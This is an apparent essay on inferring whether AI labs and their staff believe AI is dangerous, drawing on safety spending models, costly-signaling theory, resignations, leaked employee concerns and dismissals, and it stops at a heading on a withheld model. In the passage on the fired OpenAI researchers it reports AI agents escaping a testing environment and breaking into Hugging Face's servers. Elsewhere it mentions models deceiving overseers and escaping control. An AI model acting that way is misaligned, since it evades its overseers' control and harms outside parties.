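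The Pentagon's conduct shows that it will not let a supplier decide how it fights. A department that believed only in AI's power would probably act this way, but one terrified of losing control of AI might also refuse to let a private company set the limits. A frightened department, however, would have replaced Anthropic's restrictions with strict ones of its own, such as a ban on putting any model into a weapon until testers could show that it does not deceive its operators. There is little public sign that the Pentagon has done this.

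The department also gave up little. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was unlikely to say otherwise. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute.

Anthropic lost government work, and the label could drive away customers among defence contractors. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders care about something besides revenue, but the two restrictions reflect different concerns. The restriction on surveillance makes most sense if the AI works perfectly, because the worry is what a government would do with an obedient tool. Constantin reports that Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because American law permits domestic surveillance. The restriction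 on weapons could come from fear of losing control, but in February 2026 Amodei said the reason was that current models were not reliable enough. A company that saw no chance of catastrophe could adopt both restrictions out of concern for civil liberties, for soldiers' safety or for its reputation with its own staff. Anthropic was also willing to do other classified work, and it is still in court to have the label removed.

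OpenAI and xAI now supply models for the work that Anthropic lost. This is poor evidence that their leaders see no danger, because if either company had also refused, the Pentagon could have bought from the other or from Google.

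## Safety spending and the risk it implies

Armies and companies buy AI for what it can do, so their purchases reveal little about what they fear. Spending to prevent a catastrophe should reveal more, because it is wasted if no catastrophe is coming. The chance of catastrophe cancels out when a company chooses between data centres and cash, but not when it decides how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a research programme would cut that chance by a tenth. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would expect the programme to remove half a percentage point of risk, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect it to remove a hundredth of a point. If they otherwise agree, the first person should be willing to pay 50 times as much.

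In practice, safety spending is an imprecise measure of how large people think the risk is. Much of what companies call safety work also helps them sell products. And what people will pay depends not only on how large they think the risk is, but on whose lives they count and whether they think the money will help.

### How much Jones's model recommends

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar there does only as much good as a dollar of consumption. At that point:

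s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk.
- η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the chance of extinction.
- v is the value of the rest of a person's life, divided by what that person consumes in a year.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is around 180. For a rough calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades and that 1% more spending would reduce this risk by at least 0.01% of its size. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend at least about 1.8% of its income on safety.

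The result is large because people value their lives so highly compared with a year's consumption. It gives no weight to future generations.

Jones also solves a fuller version where each extra dollar does less good than the one before. His baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Money can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how this percentage changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

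| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

In ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third of them. The risk never exceeded 2%, far below the usual 10% standard for belief in danger. So heavy spending on safety would not prove that a society believed in danger by that standard, but very light spending would need explaining.

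Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. He admits there is little sense that this was the right amount, but it shows that a rich country will pay a great deal to avoid a risk of that size. The comparison is less useful for inferring beliefs, because the benefits are shared differently. A man who stayed at home in 2020 protected himself straight away, but if he pays for AI safety research, he shares the benefit with eight billion other people, so he could fear both dangers equally and still give up far more to avoid Covid.

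### From spending back to belief

The formula also runs backwards, from what a society spends to the risk it seems to believe in. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's beliefs. Suppose a society spends 0.01% of its income on preventing an AI catastrophe, which would be about $3 billion a year in the United States. If η is 0.01 and v is 180, then:

δ = 0.0001 ÷ (0.01 × 180) ≈ 0.006%

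The society acts as if the risk were about 1 in 18,000.

This assumes that whoever sets the budget counts everyone's losses in full. If the spender counts only a fraction k of the loss, the right-hand side of the formula becomes η × δ × k × v. With k at 1%, the same spending fits a risk of about 0.6%. The implied risk also rises if the spender doubts that the spending is effective. The next table gives the risk that fits spending of 0.01% of income under different assumptions.

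| Share of the loss the spender counts (k) | Risk if η is 0.01 | Risk if η is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 56% |

Low spending can therefore mean that people think the risk is tiny, care little about what happens to others, or doubt money would help. As with the woman who would pay only a quarter of a cent for a ticket on catastrophe, an observer sees only the combined result of several factors and has to guess at each one.

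For a company, k could be very small. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $1 billion on a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth about $340 billion to the US population alone. To shareholders who count only the value of their company, it is worth $100 million, a tenth of its cost. Jones notes that the laboratories' actions have huge externalities, or effects on people outside the company. Executives count their own lives and usually other people's too, but they answer to shareholders who may not want to pay to protect those lives.

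The table probably understates how much risk a low spender could believe in. It assumes that raising the budget by 1% always cuts the risk by the same proportion, which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. In Jones's fuller model, those dollars are less effective, and a society should spend nothing until the risk is large enough to justify the first one. With his baseline figures, that threshold is about 0.24% for people who count the whole loss and about 24% for people who count only 1% of it. A laboratory head who cares a little about other people could therefore think catastrophe 20% likely and still see no reason to spend anything on safety.

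Competition can also push safety spending down. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. If a laboratory loses four dollars of business for every dollar it moves from building better models to safety, each dollar of safety spending costs it five dollars. The same budget then implies a risk five times as high.

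Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and they call current spending an alarming underinvestment. They judge spending by what a benevolent planner would do on behalf of all humanity. None of the people who set budgets is such a planner, so even if the paper is right about how much the world should spend, the shortfall doesn't show that these people disbelieve in the danger.

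### What one laboratory and one government spend

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development done by AI itself took about 12%. Both figures cover a single week and exclude salaries and the computing that serves customers.

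According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall effort on safety. If the average safety researcher used a quarter as much compute as the average colleague, 6% of the compute would correspond to about 20% of the researchers.

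Publishing a share of compute is useful because outsiders have some hope of checking it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that laboratories log every job their chips run and disclose how much computing went to each purpose. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all a company's compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

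Anthropic also wrote, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it would expect its numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated on slowing down. Its beliefs about the danger would presumably not change right after such an agreement, so by its own account the numbers depend partly on what its competitors do.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's specialist body for testing advanced AI, has a tiny budget. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in mid-2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) puts its funding for the 2025 fiscal year at $10 million, or 0.00014% of the federal budget. It also received a $10 million grant in 2024 from a fund for modernising government technology, but agencies usually have to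 pay such grants back. The Senate proposed $6 million for 2026.

With η at 0.01 and v at 180, a country that spent only $10 million a year on AI risks would be acting as if the risk were about 1 in 5 million. It would be a mistake to attribute that belief to Congress, because the institute is only one part of what the government spends on AI risks, and nobody seems to have set its 2025 budget by thinking about catastrophe. Congress failed to agree on new spending for that year, so it extended the previous year's levels, including the institute's $10 million.

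A larger budget would not necessarily show fear of losing control either. Egan and colleagues recommend giving the institute $59.2 million a year and 100 staff. Their plan includes 35 specialists, of whom ten would work on cyber risks, ten on biological risks, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in AI models and five on other international adversaries. A government that believed only in AI's power would want most of these specialists. The plan also includes 20 general evaluation and AI scientists. They could look for signs that a model was escaping human control, but they could just as easily measure how far ahead American models are.

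### Safety work that also sells

A company that believed only in AI's power would keep paying for safer products until the last dollar brought in only a dollar of extra profit. One that also feared a catastrophe would spend more, because each dollar would also reduce the danger. The evidence of fear is therefore the spending beyond what profit would justify. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on safety and would have spent $900 million for the sake of sales, only the remaining $100 million is evidence of fear.

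Outsiders rarely know how much of a company's safety spending serves a commercial purpose, but some kinds of safety work have more commercial use than others. Training on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Teaching a model to follow instructions and not to invent facts is worth paying for even if AI is harmless, so spending on it is almost no evidence that a company believes AI is dangerous. By contrast, no customer will pay for research on how people could control systems far more capable than any now on sale, although it may help a company recruit researchers who are worried about the danger.

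Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons are ambiguous evidence of fear, because they protect against a disaster that could kill enormous numbers of people but also against lawsuits and a ruinous scandal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an in-house method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. One reason it gave was that it might need to resist state-sponsored attackers. Few customers would ask for that, so the goal is somewhat better evidence of fear than an ordinary filter, though the fear is of misuse rather than of losing control of AI.

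Even safety work with no direct use can help sales by improving a company's reputation. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* suggests that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped its business. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Prospective shareholders may not want to hear that their money will fund something dangerous or be spent on safety. A laboratory therefore has reasons to make its safety budget look large to customers and small to investors.

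Another weakness of safety spending figures is that they depend on how laboratories label their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition that would let regulators limit the compute used to make models more capable. They expect companies to reframe their work to avoid such a limit, and they say the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track which activities really improve capability. They therefore propose counting doubtful cases as capability work. An observer of safety spending should do the same. Otherwise a laboratory could raise its reported share from 6% to 10% by relabeling some of its work on making models follow instructions as safety research.

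Because some safety research also advances capabilities, a low safety budget can be a sign that a laboratory's head fears powerful AI. She might keep the budget low partly to avoid research that would speed up its arrival.

### Whether money is what is missing

A laboratory can reply that safety research is short of people and good ideas, not money, so its safety budget doesn't show how concerned it is. Anthropic's remark about compute is a narrow version of this reply. In Jones's terms, the reply means that safety spending has low effectiveness, which could justify spending nothing. In his baseline, society should pay for safety because the first dollar brings a benefit of about three times its cost, by a rough measure. If spending were a fifth as effective, the ratio of benefit to cost would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero even though the risk would still be 1%.

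Lack of cash is not the obstacle at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, although it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

The claim about people is harder to accept as it stands, because a shortage of safety researchers to hire does not explain how a laboratory divides the researchers it already has. It could move some of them from making models more capable to making models safer, although some would be bad at the new work or would resign, and a competitor might hire those who left.

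AI is also weakening the distinction between money and people, because money spent on compute can now buy some of the work researchers do. IT之家 reports that, by Anthropic's measure, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine copies of Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended safety research problem. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week.

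At about $22 an hour, that research is very cheap. But the task had a score, so the agents could tell whether they were improving. Nobody has a score for whether a future system will stay under control once it is capable enough to escape, and deciding what to measure may be the part that needs ideas. Anthropic's experience with its weapons filters fits this. The company had only "moderate confidence" of reaching its goal by January 2027 and warned that progress might be hard to predict, but it had a clear target to measure itself against and finished in October 2026 with an automated system.

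Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take compute for safety research from its customers or from its work on better models. In the model, taking it from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Among the simple rules that Gan tests, committing the compute before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable. If this is right, a laboratory that fears catastrophe should not wait for better ideas before setting compute aside. But this depends on the assumption that compute builds safety knowledge, which someone who blames a lack of ideas would dispute.

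An observer can avoid some of these arguments by following one laboratory over time, because how much its leaders care about strangers probably doesn't change much in a year. If Anthropic's share rose from 6% to 12% under the same definition, while its products and competitors stayed much the same, its leaders would probably have become either more worried about AI or more hopeful that research helps. The laboratory's test results might help show which. A rise would suggest worry if it came just after a model had deceived its overseers, and hope if it came after a cheap success like the one in April.

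## Public warnings, resignations and the charge of self-interest

A laboratory head who fears AI can say so publicly, so observers don't have to infer it from her budget. By mid-September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly urged a slowdown. But such warnings are easy to make, which makes them weak evidence of belief, and all three men own large stakes in the technology they were warning about. Some of their employees have given up their own stakes to say similar things.

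### When a warning is informative

Suppose a public warning about extinction would cost a laboratory c in lost sales, because some customers take fright, and bring it b in free publicity. A laboratory that believes in AI's danger gets a further benefit, d, because regulators may listen and the danger may fall. A power-only laboratory will issue the warning if b > c, and a fearful one will if b + d > c. The warning separates them only if:

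b < c < b + d

For example, suppose the cost of a warning, c, is $100 million. If the publicity is worth $150 million, both laboratories will issue the warning, so it is no evidence of what either believes. If the publicity is worth only $30 million, the power-only laboratory will not issue it, and the fearful one will if it values the reduction in danger at more than $70 million. A warning is therefore evidence of belief only if someone who did not believe it would lose by giving it.

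Political scientists use this idea to explain how a state can convince a rival that it will fight, even though a bluffing state would make the same threats. James Fearon described two methods in 1997. A state sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it badly only if it backs down, such as making a public threat that its leaders could not drop without humiliation.

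Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Two more combinations are possible. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender recovers some of the value by keeping its word. For example, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with packed bags, because packing takes effort and makes leaving easier.

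CSET has applied all four to AI, and a laboratory could use similar methods to back up a warning:

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pays now | Sunk: it builds a test centre for outside inspectors | Reducible: it buys equipment for pausing training safely, which pays off only if it pauses |
| Laboratory pays later | Instalment: it commits to ten years of outside audits of its chips | Tied hands: it promises to stop if a model fails a test, and loses face if it carries on |

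A public warning alone requires the speaker to give up very little. It constrains them slightly, since anyone who predicts extinction and keeps building AI looks like a hypocrite, but executives seem able to live with that. In March 2023, Musk and some other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models. None of them abided by it, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026).

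People seem to discount signals that cost the sender little. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the threat's cost to that country from 0 to 10. When the costs were sunk, instalment or tied-hands, respondents found a threat that cost 2 no more credible than a free one, but found a threat that cost 10 much more credible. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible at the lower level. These results concern what people believe, which can differ from what the evidence supports. In an earlier game that Quek ran, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents gave way equally often whether or not a player had sunk costs.

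Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew a different distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act that its sender means others to read, and an honest sender and a liar can both produce it. An index is behaviour that is hard to produce without the quality it indicates. A boxer's boast about his strength is a signal, and the weight he can lift is an index. The public warnings of laboratory heads are signals. A private argument between executives about extinction would be closer to an index if they did not expect outsiders to hear of it.

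### Three ways a warning could pay

Critics of the laboratories think that the laboratories gain more than they lose by issuing warnings. Alexander (2026) describes and rejects three versions of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*: warnings may advertise the product, distract people from harms that AI is already doing, or lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors.

A public warning is weaker evidence that a laboratory head believes in AI's danger if heads who believe only in its power would often warn too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that a head believes in danger is 40% before any warning, and that 80% of heads who believe in danger would warn publicly. If only 20% of power-only heads would do so, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance to 73%. If the critics are right and 70% of power-only heads would also warn, the ratio is about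 1.1 and the chance rises only to 43%.

The simplest version of the charge is that the warnings are advertising, since a machine that could outwit the human race should also be able to handle routine office work. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the possibility that the warnings are hype to attract investment, and observes that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from spending on AI safety too.

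But Lennard puts more weight on distraction. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because they came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes a similar complaint about the press. He thinks its obsession with doomsday hides the fact that American regulators no longer function.

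Kayser-Bril makes a more detailed case. He says official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the laboratory heads' statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He doubts the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed talk of extinction worked.

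He also contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which defended itself by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes the contrast to show how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be evidence that they are sincere. If telling the public that a product might kill everyone were good for business, the nuclear industry would probably have found that out over the decades and done the same.

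According to Alexander, the third version, in which the companies want rules that favour them, is the most popular. Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) argues that letting AI's builders decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the machines. A power-only laboratory would support a licence fee that it could afford and a start-up couldn't, and warning about extinction is a good way to get one. It would be less keen on a rule that applied only to the most expensive models, because only the laboratory would bear the cost.

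In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti makes the related complaint that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Sincere fear could have the same result, because someone who thinks advanced AI might escape control, or who worries about what terrorists would do with it, may want only a few closely watched companies to build it.

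Some of these critics object to the warnings without disputing that they are sincere. Lennard says that existential warnings are convenient for the industry whatever the executives think. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is hostile to the industry but thinks that the staff who raise the alarm mean it. He sees their belief as no reason for anyone else to share it, and blames it on the Rationalist community, a movement to which he says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs. If he is right, the warnings are good evidence that the staff believe AI is dangerous but poor evidence that it is.

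### Alexander's replies

Alexander's first reply is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, who both began warning the public in 2023. He says neither is affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton left Google to give his warnings. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

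The survey shows that an expert can hold this belief without being paid to. It doesn't show how often an executive who believes only in AI's power would fake it, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of an executive's warning. It can, however, raise an observer's initial estimate of the chance that the speaker believes in danger. If the survey leads an observer to start at 50% instead of 40%, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the estimate to about 52%. Most of the increase from 40% comes from the survey. It is also uncertain whether executives resemble the researchers, since people who decide to found AI companies may be unusually optimistic.

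A better reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about strategy with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. None of the three supposed benefits was available to him, so his part in the debate is strong evidence that he believed in the danger at the time.

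Altman's early warnings are less useful as evidence of belief. He said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but he co-founded OpenAI that same year, and such warnings could help a new laboratory recruit staff and raise money.

An early statement is evidence of what someone believed at the time, and people change their minds. Suppose the 2013 debate makes it 95% likely that Amodei believed in the danger then. Suppose also that someone who believed in it in 2013 has an 80% chance of still believing in it, and that someone who did not has a 30% chance of believing in it now. The chance that he believes in it now is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 78%. Even certainty about 2013 would raise this only to 80%, the assumed chance that the belief lasted. That chance could be lower for a man whose fortune depends on AI, because he has a strong motive to persuade himself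 that it is manageable.

In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two that was about to become three. He feared an arms race and hoped that AI developers would cooperate. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined to executives how a coalition of laboratories might avert a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. Alexander also says that Amodei constantly insisted the company's work was too dangerous to release.

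These disputes come closer to indices than anything Amodei has published, because he was arguing with colleagues and the arguments made his working life harder. But they bring the evidence forward by only four years, and part of it rests on the memory of a man Amodei had hired.

Finally, Alexander argues that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". The stock market gives him some support, since Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings, although some large buyers of chips gained on the worst day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus for its share offering, where warnings meant as advertising ought to be strongest.

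Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all profit from AI, but their leaders have mostly dismissed or avoided talk of extinction. If such talk helped sell products, one would expect to hear it from them too. This suggests that executives who believe in AI's power but not its danger rarely give warnings. The argument is partly circular, because observers put these executives in that group largely because of what they say. A young company that needs attention may also gain more from a frightening claim than Microsoft would.

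The weakness of this reply is that the motive for a warning depends on what the executive expected to gain, and executives can misjudge. An executive who thought in August that a warning would help his company may have learned otherwise when the shares fell. The reply is also much stronger against the advertising charge than against the charge about rules, because a company might accept a bad week on the stock market in exchange for a law that protects it for ten years.

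Together, the replies make it hard to believe that the warnings were invented for profit. But executives may still hold a real belief and mention it when doing so is useful. Altman's request for licensing in 2023 and his opposition to government approval in 2025 would fit this pattern. If so, an observer could trust that he held the belief but could learn little about its current strength from how forcefully he expressed it.

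### What people gave up to leave

An employee who resigns usually gives up more than an executive who writes an essay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from criticising the company. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80%.

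He could have resigned, signed a non-disparagement clause and kept the $2 million. He was willing to lose the money to stay free to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he had something he badly wanted to say. A person might also refuse such a clause out of principle or anger at an employer, but these motives don't explain why he then made AI risk his career.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he had been there for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but they left after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

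The timing is the most telling part, because an employee who merely disliked the job or had a better offer would normally wait another two months for that much money. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still has a financial stake in AI. Those shares would also have made the money easier to give up.

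People can also gain from resigning. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, and a person with that audience can find work as a campaigner or commentator. But few people could have counted on such a response, since hardly any resignations attract so much attention, and the loss of the shares was certain.

Bode emphasizes how briefly Coxon, 27, had worked at Anthropic. That is a reason to doubt how much he knew about the company, and perhaps to doubt his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", but not to doubt that he believes it himself. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He left because models were becoming harder to monitor and because he expected that a race between companies would lead them to cut corners.

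### Those who stay

Most employees of the laboratories have not resigned, but this is only weak evidence that they are not afraid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of staff who believe in danger resign over it publicly each year, compared with 0.1% of staff who don't believe in it but want attention or revenge. A public resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 30, and staying has a ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.97. If an observer starts with a 40% chance that an employee believes in danger, a resignation raises it to 95%, and staying for a year lowers it to 39%.

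For the same reason, the number of resignations is a poor guide to how many staff are worried. If ten people resign from a laboratory over safety in one year, they could be 3% of about 330 worried employees or 0.3% of about 3,300.

Some believers stay. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply is much better evidence of what he thinks than his continued employment is, because it is hard to see how the reply helped the company.

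People disagree about whether a believer should stay. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the view that worried companies and employees must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible. Near superintelligence, they would pause together and use their lead to do safety research with help from very advanced AI. The plan requires those companies to have good safety teams, so a frightened researcher who accepts it has a reason to keep her job.

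Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, and that on balance reasonable versions of the approach might help Alexander's fallback plan. But he agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare in case no pause happens.

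In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's plan with the openly domineering attitude of an American technology entrepreneur. He argues that, despite their very different tones, both mean in practice that the good side must build powerful AI quickly, before the bad side does. He also writes that if you think superintelligent AI might be able to destroy the world within three years, it is natural to wonder whether people who sincerely believe this and still build it at full speed belong to a death cult.

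If Buterin is right about the resemblance, an observer can't tell the anxious researcher from the nationalist by watching them work. They would act differently only near the end of the race, when the researcher would want to use up the lead on safety work and the nationalist would want to use it for national advantage.

An employee's choice of work inside the company could reveal more in the meantime. A researcher who fears AI and stays in order to reduce the danger should want to work on safety. If she moves there from a better-paid job making models more capable, she gives up money for work that would matter less to her if AI were safe. Someone who says that staying is the responsible choice, but works full-time on making models more capable, needs a more elaborate explanation of how that work reduces the danger.

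Resignations also change who works at a laboratory. If 40 of its 100 researchers believe AI is dangerous and 20 of them leave in protest, the share of believers falls from 40% to 25%. The laboratory's future conduct will probably show less fear than before, even though the public has heard 20 alarming stories and may decide that the laboratory is full of frightened people.

### Letters, leaks and dismissals

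Employees can also speak up without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing took more nerve than answering an anonymous survey, but a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once, and the signatories would give up nothing unless governments acted on their request. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% might sign, since having the tools does not commit anyone to using them. The signatures also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because colleagues discuss such letters and persuade one another.

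In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

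Anonymous sources can't become famous by speaking out, so they lack one common motive for resigning publicly. They may still be motivated by office politics, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may be the most alarmed. But complaints that a company's products are too dangerous to sell are poor advertising, especially when they come with the charge that its leaders can't be trusted.

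Both companies defended themselves. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

The reports suggest that staff and executives at the same company disagree about the danger despite having access to much of the same evidence, so an observer can't treat the staff's fear as the company's belief. A laboratory can employ many frightened people and still act as if none of its staff were afraid, just as the three-member board carries on building although each member believes in danger. Its conduct depends on who has the authority to decide and on what happens to those who object.

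In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

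The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought METR in after its own AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

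Outsiders don't know what information changed hands, so they can't settle which account is right. A laboratory that deeply feared AI would still need to keep secrets, perhaps more than any other, because a leak could help a less careful competitor. It might dismiss people who broke its rules even if it shared their fears. If the researchers' account is correct, the dismissals show that somebody with authority at OpenAI put the company's interests above outside scrutiny. That person may have thought the danger was small, or that OpenAI needed to stay strong to deal with it. How much access OpenAI gives outside monitors, which the researchers urged it to protect, is better evidence on this point than either side's account of the dispute.

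The researchers also feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. If they were right, both dissent and silence among OpenAI's staff should now be interpreted differently. Suppose the share of worried employees who speak up has dropped from 50% to 20%, and the share of other employees who do so from 5% to 1%. The likelihood ratio for speaking up would have risen from 10 to 20, because only people with strong convictions would still take the risk. The ratio for silence would have moved from about 0.53 to 0.81, making silence much weaker evidence that employees aren't worried.

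## Withheld models and proposals to slow down

A laboratory that holds back a finished model gives up sales, much as an employee who resigns in protest gives up shares. Laboratories did this several times in 2026, and their leaders also asked the whole industry to slow down. To judge this conduct, an observer has to ask what the company gave up, which danger it had in mind, and what a company that believed only in AI's power would have done in the same position.

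### Claude Mythos Preview

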